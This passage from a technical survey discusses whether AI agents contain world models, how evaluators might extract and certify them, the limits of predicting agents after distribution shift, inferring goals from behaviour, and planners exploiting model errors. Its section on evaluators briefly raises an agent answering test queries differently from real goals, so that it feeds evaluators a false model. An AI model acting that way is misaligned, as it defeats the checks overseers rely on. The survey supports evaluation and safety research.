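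Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption and makes its worst-case bound useless. The method still recovered an accurate world model when the agent's average regret was low. However, the experimenters had given every agent an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but does not test whether an agent would acquire a model if trained without one.

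The environment also shows how little the theorem implies about an agent's structure. The environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. For goals of depth 51, the evaluator needs 25 queries about each combination, or 50,000 in total. A lookup table with the right first move for each query, and fixed routes between the states, would meet all the proof's requirements. It would contain the transition probabilities in the sense that someone could calculate them from its entries, but it would not predict or plan anything.

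Theorem 1 is easier to connect with an agent's structure if the agent can handle every goal. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no physical table could hold an answer for each. An agent of realistic size would need to work out the answers, and a world model is an obvious way to do that. This argument about size is plausible, but Richens and colleagues do not prove it.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

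Many AI systems choose partly at random, and few see the complete state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to both cases.

For agents that act at random, the evaluator needs to know which first move is more likely. The failure rate must also be below one half. An agent that chose its arm by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. With m turns, Cifuentes bounds the error by

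√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

In the earlier example, with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 25 turns, this gives about 0.19 instead of 0.105. Cifuentes finds the weaker guarantee reasonable, because randomised methods can often solve a problem with less understanding than deterministic ones need.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same to it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually turn the valve the required number of times, even if it never knows that it has done so. The agent needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it commits to "at most k" or "more than k".

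This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state of the environment. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes also warns that the result might not hold if the agent is penalised for taking too long. Real tasks usually have deadlines, and people usually judge success by what they can observe.

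Cifuentes also found simpler queries for deterministic agents. The ten-turn question about the valve involves all 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures, but his queries compare only two sequences at a time, such as several openings in a row against several failures in a row. If the true probability of the valve opening is 0.7, a perfect agent would rather bet on three openings in a row (34%) than on one failure (30%), but on one failure rather than four openings in a row (24%). These two choices place the probability between 0.682 and 0.725. With these queries, the error falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in Theorem 1, and the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

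### Average results and untested distinctions

Theorem 1 requires a low failure rate on every goal the method uses, but test reports usually give averages. Nayebi therefore assumes only a low average regret over the queries. He treats each query as a bet between two alternatives and allows the agent to bet at random.

The regret from a wrong bet depends on how much the alternatives differ. If the better one succeeds 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, choosing the worse one loses two thirds of the achievable success. If the figures are 51% and 49%, the same mistake loses only about 4%. A low average regret therefore shows that the agent rarely bets wrong when one alternative is much better, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent chooses when the alternatives are nearly equal.

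From this, Nayebi derives a bound on the average error across all transitions. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of turns grows, but another part is always larger than the average regret. An average regret of 0.1 therefore keeps the bound above 0.1, however many turns there are. An average can also hide a serious mistake. An agent could have an excellent model of 99 transitions and be completely wrong about the hundredth, which might be the one that matters most.

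Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test, such as the tunnel time in the bridge example. However many tasks the evaluator uses, success can show that the agent has modelled a fact only if the right choice in at least one task depends on that fact.

For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi states the tests in terms of observations, which avoids the difficulty with Cifuentes's result. One test might be a bet on whether the robot will see water flow if it turns the valve twice. A single bet shows only whether the agent should expect water more than half the time. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such bets do not always determine the underlying probabilities.

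An evaluator can recover the agent's probabilities by offering it a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The evaluator repeats the offer with different lotteries and records where the agent switches from one option to the other. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For example, with ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

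Nayebi's results also apply to memory. Suppose a valve looks the same whether or not someone has greased it, but usually opens only if someone has. An agent that does not remember whether someone greased it has to bet the same way in both cases, so it will often lose in one of them. Low regret on a mixture of such cases therefore proves that the agent's memory distinguishes them, but this holds only for distinctions that affect the bets.

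### Certificates for single transitions

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic agent can meet a single standard on every goal. If an agent does 1% worse than the best policy on one task, it will do about 50% worse than the best policy when the goal is to complete that task 69 times in a row, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Lu and colleagues prove that an imperfect deterministic agent whose next action depends only on its goal and the current state will fall below any fixed standard on some deep enough goal.

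This weakens the claim that very deep goals can compensate for a high failure rate. For such an agent, the worst failure rate over all goals approaches one as depth increases, and the bound in Theorem 1 becomes useless when that rate reaches one. The theorem can still apply if the agent remains competent at the few goals that the proof uses, but the evaluator then has to show competence at those particular goals, not just claim general ability.

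Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. Their queries compare exactly r openings with exactly r + 1. With ten turns and a true probability of 0.7, a perfect agent prefers seven openings to six and seven to eight. These choices place the probability between 7/11 and 8/11, or 0.636 and 0.727. For a certified transition and a failure rate below one half, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

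With n = 51, a failure rate of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, Lu and colleagues' bound is about 0.043, compared with 0.105 from Theorem 1. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues call n the goal depth when they state their theorem but use it as the number of turns in their proof. A goal of depth 51 allows 25 turns, for which their bound is about 0.055, still roughly half the figure from Theorem 1. Their own comparison exaggerates the improvement by putting the same n into both formulas.

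The second part of the bound does not depend on n. In this example it leaves a floor of about 0.031, so the bound from Theorem 1 is tighter once the goal depth passes about 490. Lu and colleagues' method is most useful when goals are fairly short and the agent makes very few mistakes. If the failure rate is 0.01, the floor falls to about 0.003.

The experimenters tested the method in a maze with 625 positions, where the agent planned its route using a model it had built from limited experience. They placed a key and a door at transitions that the method had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently took a nearly optimal route to the key and door, but often got stuck in loops when its goal was to write on the paper. The method had correctly identified where the agent's model was reliable enough to use. As in the earlier experiment,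 though, the agent had an explicit model and the environment was simple.

A missing certificate is harder to interpret, because the agent may have a false belief about the transition, or it may have an accurate model and plan badly. For this reason, Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent may know more than its choices reveal, and that probing a network's internal activity could sometimes find this knowledge.

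### What an evaluator would need to know

All these theorems start from regret, but a log of results records only how often the agent succeeded. A success rate of 72% means a failure rate of 0.1 if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, but 0.28 if the best policy would always succeed. The evaluator generally needs an accurate model of the environment to calculate the best achievable result.

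The problem is most obvious in the valve queries. The best chance of getting at most seven openings in ten turns depends on the probability that the valve opens, which the evaluator is trying to recover. The evaluator can avoid this problem by assuming that the best policy would always succeed, since that can only overstate the agent's failure rate. But near the switching point, even a perfect agent succeeds only about half the time. The evaluator can therefore show only that the failure rate is no more than about one half, which raises the bound in the main example from 0.105 to 0.14.

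Measuring the agent's success also produces direct evidence about the valve. If the robot attempts one of the 25-turn goals 100 times and completes every turn, the evaluator sees 2,500 turns. Counting how often the valve opens gives its probability of opening to within about 0.02 with 95% confidence, about five times tighter than the bound from Theorem 1. An evaluator who has measured the agent's competence this way no longer needs to infer the valve's behaviour from the agent.

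Lu and colleagues' procedure makes the requirement explicit by taking the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. It works out which probabilities are consistent with the agent's choices at the claimed failure rate, and issues a certificate only if the true one is among them. Lu and colleagues suggest getting the true value from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements, which is practical for a few important transitions. The certificate therefore rests on comparing the model implied by the agent's choices with observations of the world, rather than on results alone.

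Theorem 1 is more useful to an evaluator in reverse, as a way to disprove a claim of general competence. If the agent's choices imply a probability that is further from the truth than the bound allows, the agent cannot be as competent as claimed, even if it has not yet failed at anything. Suppose the choices imply a 0.7 chance that the valve opens, but measurements put it at 0.5. The error of 0.2 means that the agent's failure rate is at least 0.75 on some goal of depth 51 or less. In one such goal, the agent chooses whether to aim for at most 17 openings in 25 turns or for more than 17. An agent that plans with a probability of 0.7 will choose more than 17 and succeed about 2% of the time, while the other choice would succeed about 98% of the time.

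Several proposals for AI safety need an accurate model of the environment so that someone can check an agent's plans in advance, but people may not be able to build one for a complex domain. Richens and colleagues suggest that if a capable agent already contains such a model, its developers could extract it. But if nobody can model the domain, the developers can't calculate the best achievable result, so they would have to trust, to some extent, that the agent is competent. They would also have to assume that the agent responds to test queries as it would to real goals. The method uses only the agent's first moves, so an agent that responded differently to test queries could produce a false model without ever failing at a task.

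Theorem 1 also recovers the environment's true probabilities, which may differ from those the agent acts on. Recovering the agent's own model, including errors like agent B's false tunnel time, requires assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible by that model's standard. The failure rate δ then measures how badly the agent plans with its model, and the same error bound applies. If neither assumption holds, the extracted numbers may describe neither the environment nor anything inside the agent.

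The assumption about the agent's own model is better suited to finding mistakes, because it does not require the agent to succeed in the real world. But it presupposes that the agent has a world model and acts on it, which the original theorem was meant to help establish. An evaluator can start from measured success and learn about the environment, or assume that a model exists and learn what the agent believes, but neither approach can identify the model behind an agent's choices from a record of success alone.

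## When the same behaviour fits different models

An evaluator who can't identify an agent's model from its successes could also check its predictions. Suppose the agent correctly predicts the effects of every decision open to it in the environment where it trained. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even this evidence may not be enough to determine what the agent will do when conditions change. The evidence in the bridge example was much weaker, since neither navigation agent's log contained a trip through the tunnel.

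### Causal models and grounding

Bellot and colleagues describe both the real environment and the agent's world model as structural causal models. In these models, a function sets each variable's value from other variables and from unobserved factors, which follow some probability distribution. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. For example, a patient's blood pressure normally depends on fitness, but a strong enough drug can hold it at a set level regardless of fitness.

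The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model. This model is a mathematical description that fits the agent's behaviour, and it need not match any component inside the agent.

An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for all the observed variables V after every possible decision d. This means that P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every d, where P̂ comes from the agent's model and P from the real environment. This is a demanding test of the agent's predictions because it includes decisions that the agent would normally avoid.

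Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can predict about a grounded agent after a distribution shift. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can prove that it will avoid at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. If the agent has only two possible decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 to maximise recoveries. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI is grounded, so it correctly predicts these rates and how often each blood pressure level occurs together with recovery under each treatment.

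The AI then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models, called M and N here, that both fit the training data. Each model divides patients into five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. The table shows which types recover.

| Patient type | Level without the drug | No drug, treatment 0 | No drug, treatment 1 | Drug, model M, treatment 0 | Drug, model M, treatment 1 | Drug, model N, treatment 0 | Drug, model N, treatment 1 |
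|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Without the drug, M and N agree about every type, so they give the same probability for anything an observer could measure in training. With the drug, they still agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, because the training data contain no such patients at level 1. An AI with model M will choose treatment 1, which it expects to cure 80% of patients instead of 20%. An AI with model N will choose treatment 0, which it expects to cure 80% instead of 40%.

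The training patients who were at level 1 without the drug don't settle the question. Treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 cured half, but these patients are all of types 1 and 4. The drug puts every type at level 1, and the other types may differ from these two in ways that affect recovery.

Suppose M is the true model of the patients and the AI has model N. In training, the AI chose treatment 1 and achieved the best possible recovery rate, and its predictions for both treatments were perfect. With the new patients it will choose treatment 0 and cure 20% of them, when it could have cured 80%. Neither its results nor a check of its model on the training data could have revealed the error. More patients of the same kind would not have helped either, since M and N predict identical data for such patients.

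### When an observer can rule out a decision

The training data limit what can happen after the shift. Under treatment 1, 40% of the training patients were at level 1 and recovered. The drug leaves these patients' blood pressure as it was, so treatment 1 must still cure at least 40%. Anywhere from none to all of the 60% who were at level 0 might recover at level 1, so treatment 1 could cure between 40% and 100%. The same reasoning gives a range of 20% to 80% for treatment 0. The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

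Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues generalises this comparison. For an agent that has no further information about the individual case, the observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) × E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here z is the value that the shift will impose, and P_d(z) is the share of training cases under decision d that had this value. E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left side is the worst result d could have after the shift, and the right side is the best result d* could have.

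In the example, the worst case for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.8, so treatment 1's advantage could be as low as −0.4. Model N reaches this limit. Treatment 0's advantage could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

Training helps most when the new conditions were common in it. Suppose 80% of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates among them. Treatment 1 would then cure at least 80% of patients who take the drug, and treatment 0 at most 60%. Without knowing which model the AI has, the observer could predict that it will choose treatment 1. With these recovery rates, level 1 has to occur in more than two thirds of training cases for the observer to make this prediction. If it occurs in half of them or fewer, no difference in recovery rates is large enough.

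The condition is harder to meet if the agent also sees context about each patient, such as whether they have a symptom, because fixing blood pressure might change which patients have it. Suppose that 80% of training patients are at level 1 and a tenth of those have the symptom. These known cases make up 8% of all patients. The other 20%, whose responses to the drug are unknown, might all develop the symptom after the shift. Even if treatment 1 cured every known case and treatment 0 cured none, treatment 1 might then cure only 29% (8/28) of the patients with the symptom, while treatment 0 might cure 71% (20/28).

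Theorem 1 gives an exact limit on which decisions the training data can rule out. If the inequality fails for every alternative d, some model that fits the data makes d* at least as good as the alternatives, so no analysis of the same data could rule d* out. If the inequality holds for some d, then d* is worse than d in reality too, because the true model is one of those that fit the data. But the theorem rules out only decisions with lower utility for the agent, so an observer can use it to exclude a dangerous decision only if that decision also serves the agent's objective poorly.

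### Vaguer shifts and weaker assumptions

So far the observer and the agent have known exactly what the shift does. If they know only that something about blood pressure has changed, no training data can limit what the agent might prefer. Some information about the new environment can restore a limit. In a variation on the example, the AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom are at level 1 for reasons nobody has identified. Bellot and colleagues calculate that, among patients at level 1, treatment 1's advantage is at least −0.55. For treatment 0, they can say only that the advantage is at least −1, which is no limit. These bounds are conservative, so the AI could be more predictable than this.

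Perfect grounding is unrealistic, and Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent whose predicted probabilities may be off by up to 0.1. In the original example, the lowest possible advantage then falls from −0.4 to about −0.55 for treatment 1, and from −0.8 to about −0.88 for treatment 0. They estimated these figures by random sampling, so the true limits may be slightly lower. An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If the agent reliably notices only differences above λ, the observer can rule out a decision only when its disadvantage certainly exceeds λ.

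### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer can learn even less from a grounded agent's behaviour about whether the agent regards its decisions as fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if it would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of one group. The agent might expect the rate to be anything from 0% to 100% had those patients belonged to the other group, so the change lies between −0.6 and +0.4. A range of this kind always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the agent believes it is acting unfairly, or that it believes it is close to acting fairly.

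The AI's beliefs about harm are easier to bound. Here a treatment harms a patient if the patient does not recover but would have recovered with the other treatment. The training data show how often each treatment works, but not whether both would work for the same patient. Treatment 1 fails for 40% of patients and treatment 0 works for 40%, so the AI must believe that choosing treatment 1 harms between 0% and 40% of patients. The figure is 20% in both M and N, because only type 3 patients recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1.

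The paper's printed general formula does not match its definition of harm, because it uses the chosen treatment's success rate instead of the failure rate. If both treatments always worked, the printed formula would give a harm of 1, although nobody would be worse off. With the failure rate, the harm is at most the smaller of the chosen treatment's failure rate and the other treatment's success rate. A treatment that fails for 5% of patients can therefore harm at most 5% of them.

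### Evidence that separates the models

A small experiment could show whether M or N is true of the patients, which even data on millions of patients under the old conditions could not. Doctors could give 20 randomly chosen patients the second drug and treatment 1. M predicts about 16 recoveries and N about 8. If the doctors accept M when at least 13 patients recover, they have about a 3% chance of rejecting M if it is true and about a 2% chance of accepting it if N is true.

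Knowing the mechanism could also help. If blood pressure is only a symptom, the drug won't affect recovery, and the treatments will still cure 60% and 40%. If blood pressure does affect recovery, and no unobserved factor influences both, the treatments will cure 100% and 50%, as they did among the level 1 patients in training. Either fact would rule out N. Bellot and colleagues show that the range also narrows under the weaker assumption that a measured variable accounts for the factors that influence both blood pressure and recovery.

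This evidence is about the patients, and the AI might still have the wrong model. The evaluator also has to find out what the AI predicts for patients who take the drug. The evaluator can tell the AI about the drug and see which treatment it picks, or inspect how it calculates its predictions, if anyone can interpret its internals. The evaluator can then compare the AI's prediction with the experiment.

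### Agents that cope with every shift

An earlier theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received another treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how that treatment affects their diseases and symptoms.

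The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that does not depend on other variables, such as fixing everyone's blood pressure or raising it by the same amount. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which each intervention happens with a known probability. The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes.

For example, suppose that a fraction q of the medical AI's patients take the second drug, and the AI knows q but not which patients they are. Treatment 1 beats treatment 0 by 0.2 without the drug. According to model N, it is worse by 0.4 with the drug, so its average advantage is 0.2(1 − q) − 0.4q. This is zero when q is 1/3, so an AI with model N will switch to treatment 0 once more than a third of its patients take the drug, while an AI with model M will never switch. An observer who sees a switch at 1/3 can calculate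 the 0.4 disadvantage from that.

If the agent is optimal under every mixture, Richens and Everitt recover the full causal structure and all the probabilities that matter for its utility. If its regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to keep regret low under such shifts.

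The theorem applies only when the observer knows the agent's utility function and the agent's decision does not affect utility by changing the environment. The second condition excludes most tasks with several steps. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as those where a variable changes how widely the results vary but not their average. An observer then can't learn anything about that variable from the agent's choices. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the theorem to some sequential decisions.

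The two results are compatible because they start from different evidence. Bellot and colleagues assume only that the AI predicts accurately in the training environment, which it would do with either M or N. Richens and Everitt assume that it also makes good decisions in the shifted environments. If M is true, an AI with model N cures 20% of the patients who take the drug when it could have cured 80%. Its regret is therefore 0.6, which is too high for the earlier theorem to apply.

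Agents trained in several environments fall between these cases. Suppose a shift will fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 30% of ordinary patients already match both. If the AI also trained in a clinic that fixes diet, where 80% of patients have the right blood pressure, the observer can use the 80% in place of the 30% and may be able to rule out a treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that such extra environments can tighten the limits on the agent's preference.

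The theorem by Richens and Everitt establishes what a robust agent must know, but not whether a particular agent is robust. To measure the medical AI's regret on patients who take the drug, an evaluator would need the same data that would distinguish M from N.

### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

All these results also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues briefly relax this assumption by letting the AI pursue its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers. Treatment 1's lowest possible advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions relate, it falls to −1, and the AI's behaviour in training no longer rules anything out.

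Working out an agent's goal from its behaviour is difficult even if the observer can watch it in every situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats an agent's policy as the result of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes the agent's biases and false beliefs. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its proof applies to any policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces the policy from the reward function.

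Three explanations fit an AI that always gives treatment 1. It may plan well and want patients to recover, it may want them to stay ill but always choose the action that serves that goal least, or it may have no goal and follow a fixed rule. More observations cannot separate the first two explanations, because the AI would act the same way in every environment under either one.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they argue that preferring the simplest one does not help. Any program that produces a policy needs only a short addition to present the policy as a fixed rule. Reversing both the goal and the planner is an equally short addition, little more than two minus signs.

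They also argue that a realistic account of a person, including their biases, is more complicated than these artificial explanations. This conjecture is less convincing. Human behaviour is complicated, so a realistic account could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate it. But the problem of reversed goals would remain even if the conjecture were false.

### How assumptions about rationality help

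Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot infer an agent's goals from its behaviour alone, but must also make assumptions about its rationality. They hope that a few weak assumptions will be enough.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some of the agents were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning while inferring their rewards. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks and that its planning is close to optimal. To build in the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner.

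The experimenters then measured what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. The average was 86.4% with the initial training and 2.6% without it. Yet the network without the initial training often predicted the agents' actions better. When the experimenters moved the walls in the grids, it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the other network. An evaluator who judged the two networks by their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the agent's rewards.

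The assumption of near-optimal planning had a drawback as well as a benefit. A neural network is only an approximate planner, and when Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact one, the score for an optimal agent rose from about 87% to 98%. The loss from approximation was larger than the gain from learning the agents' biases. The experiments also used simple simulated tasks, so they don't show how well the method would work on people or on more capable AI systems.

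Researchers can infer more from an agent's behaviour if they assume more about how it chooses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that infer preferences by assuming that people choose rationally, apart from some random variation. Under such assumptions, observing an agent in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough can determine its rewards up to an added constant. Researchers working with Google Maps used this approach to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and, according to Rawat and Rust, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

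People using these methods usually need to know, or assume, what the agent expects its actions to do. Without that knowledge, they could mistake navigation agent B, which has a false belief about the tunnel, for agent C, which wants to stay above ground.

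## What an accurate model guarantees about results

An agent's record of success cannot identify the model behind its choices. Inferring results from the model seems safer, because an agent that predicts the effects of its actions accurately and plans well with those predictions should get the results it expects. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration, quantifies this by bounding the difference between the reward a policy receives according to a model and the reward it receives in reality.

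### From one-step errors to long-run results

Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. A policy's value is the expected total of its discounted rewards, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that matter. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the highest possible value is 100.

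The lemma also needs a measure of the model's error. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any event at the next step. If a valve opens with probability 0.7 and the model's probability is 0.69, the distance is 0.01. We write δ for the largest such distance over all states and actions. Some papers instead add up the absolute differences between the probabilities, which doubles the figure. We assume for now that the model's rewards are correct.

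The true value V of a policy in a state s, and the value V̂ according to the model, are

V(s) = R(s) + γ × (average of V over the true next states)

V̂(s) = R(s) + γ × (average of V̂ over the predicted next states)

Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. The immediate reward R(s) cancels when one line is subtracted from the other, so the difference has only two sources. The model may predict the wrong next states. At worst it moves a share δ of the probability from a state worth 1/(1 − γ) to a state worth nothing, which changes the average by δ/(1 − γ). The model may also misjudge what the next state is worth, by at most D. Both errors lie one step ahead, so the discount applies to both:

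D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the simulation lemma:

D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

With a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the first inequality becomes D ≤ 0.99 + 0.99D, so D is at most 99. Under this bound, a model that is never wrong by more than one percentage point about the next step could still misjudge a policy's value by 99 out of a possible 100. Reducing the error to 0.0001 lowers the bound to about 1.

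The formula multiplies an error in the predicted transitions by the square of the horizon, whereas an error in the predicted rewards is multiplied by the horizon only once. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less serious. In this example, misjudging every reward by 0.01 changes the value by at most 1.

### What a tighter bound adds

The derivation above is too pessimistic over long horizons. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, until the misplaced shares add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. With an error of 0.01, that is 37% after 100 steps. Adding up the discounted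 reward that could be lost outside the overlap gives

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

| Discount | Highest possible value | Error 0.01, original bound | Error 0.01, tight bound | Error 0.0001, original bound | Error 0.0001, tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 99.9 | 90.8 |

The two bounds almost agree when errors are small and horizons are short. The new bound matters when the old one is higher than the largest possible value, as in the bottom row.

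Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the tight bound, so no proof can improve on it without further assumptions. In one version of their case, a pump earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good. If the model predicts that the pump never breaks, but it really has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, its estimated value is 100 and its true value is about 50.3. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how developers train models, not from finer analysis of the gap.

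The bound compares one policy's predicted and actual value, but a user wants to know how much value the agent loses by planning with an imperfect model. The model's estimate may be too low by D for the best policy and too high by D for another, so the agent may choose a policy that is worse by up to 2D. With a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the loss could be as much as 99.5 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. With an error of 0.0001, the limit is about 2. If the planner fails to find the best policy in its own model, that shortfall adds to the loss. The guarantee also assumes that the agent pursues the reward in the formula.

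### Why a low average error can mislead

The lemma requires the error to be small for every state and action, whereas tests of a model usually measure its average error over a dataset. Suppose one in 10,000 transitions in the test data uses a shortcut, and the model is completely wrong about the shortcut and perfect about everything else. Its average error is 0.0001, the same figure that kept the value error below 1. But the model predicts that the shortcut leads to a state with a reward of 1 per step forever, when it leads to one with no reward. If no other route looks as good, the agent will take the shortcut every time, expecting a value of 99 and getting 0.

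An average error can support a guarantee if it covers the right situations. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy would visit inside the model. In the example, that average would give the shortcut a large weight. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes another version, which averages the error over the training data but adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. The agent's policy departs sharply at the shortcut, so this version would not guarantee a good result either.

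A planner favours plans whose value its model overestimates (the optimiser's curse), and it can also move into situations where the model's errors are much larger than in any test. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how optimisation can lead a policy to unfamiliar states because the model wrongly predicts high returns there.

The resulting plans can be physically impossible. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes a planner that found actions which, according to its model, would let a simulated humanoid float in mid-air. Another planner tried to get a ball into a cup by passing it through the bottom. This second planner's model had represented collisions between ball and cup adequately on ordinary trajectories, so testing it on those would not have predicted the failure.

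### Searching longer and doing worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how exploitation grows as a planner searches. In one test, the planner used DINO-WM, a published world model that predicts features of camera images, for a simulated task of moving through a door between two rooms. The planner tried 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 that the model predicted would end closest to the goal, and drew new sequences similar to those. It repeated this 30 times. On each of 148 problems, the researchers carried out the planner's current plan after every round.

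The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, while the model kept predicting better results for the chosen plans. By the end, the planner failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data reduced this to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the limit made no difference, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

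The model's predicted distance from the goal barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones in the two-room task, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the actions with the prediction was more useful. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the sum of the actions between two successive predicted states. They then penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred sum, which raised success from 39% to 76% without changing the world model.

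Serious exploitation is not universal, however. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, six lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved, while the other seven lost between 14% and 68%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns in a task where an agent swings up a jointed pendulum, over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. It suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step helped. Replanning lets an agent correct an error before acting on the rest of a bad plan, but the first action may be irreversible.

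### How far ahead a planner can safely look

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a stricter definition of exploitation. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that when an agent can vary its policy continuously, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality or gives them all the same score. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not remove the problem, and restricting it to a finite list of policies does not always help. When the error is in the reward function rather than the model, however, a finite list usually allows an imperfect substitute reward function that reverses no ranking.

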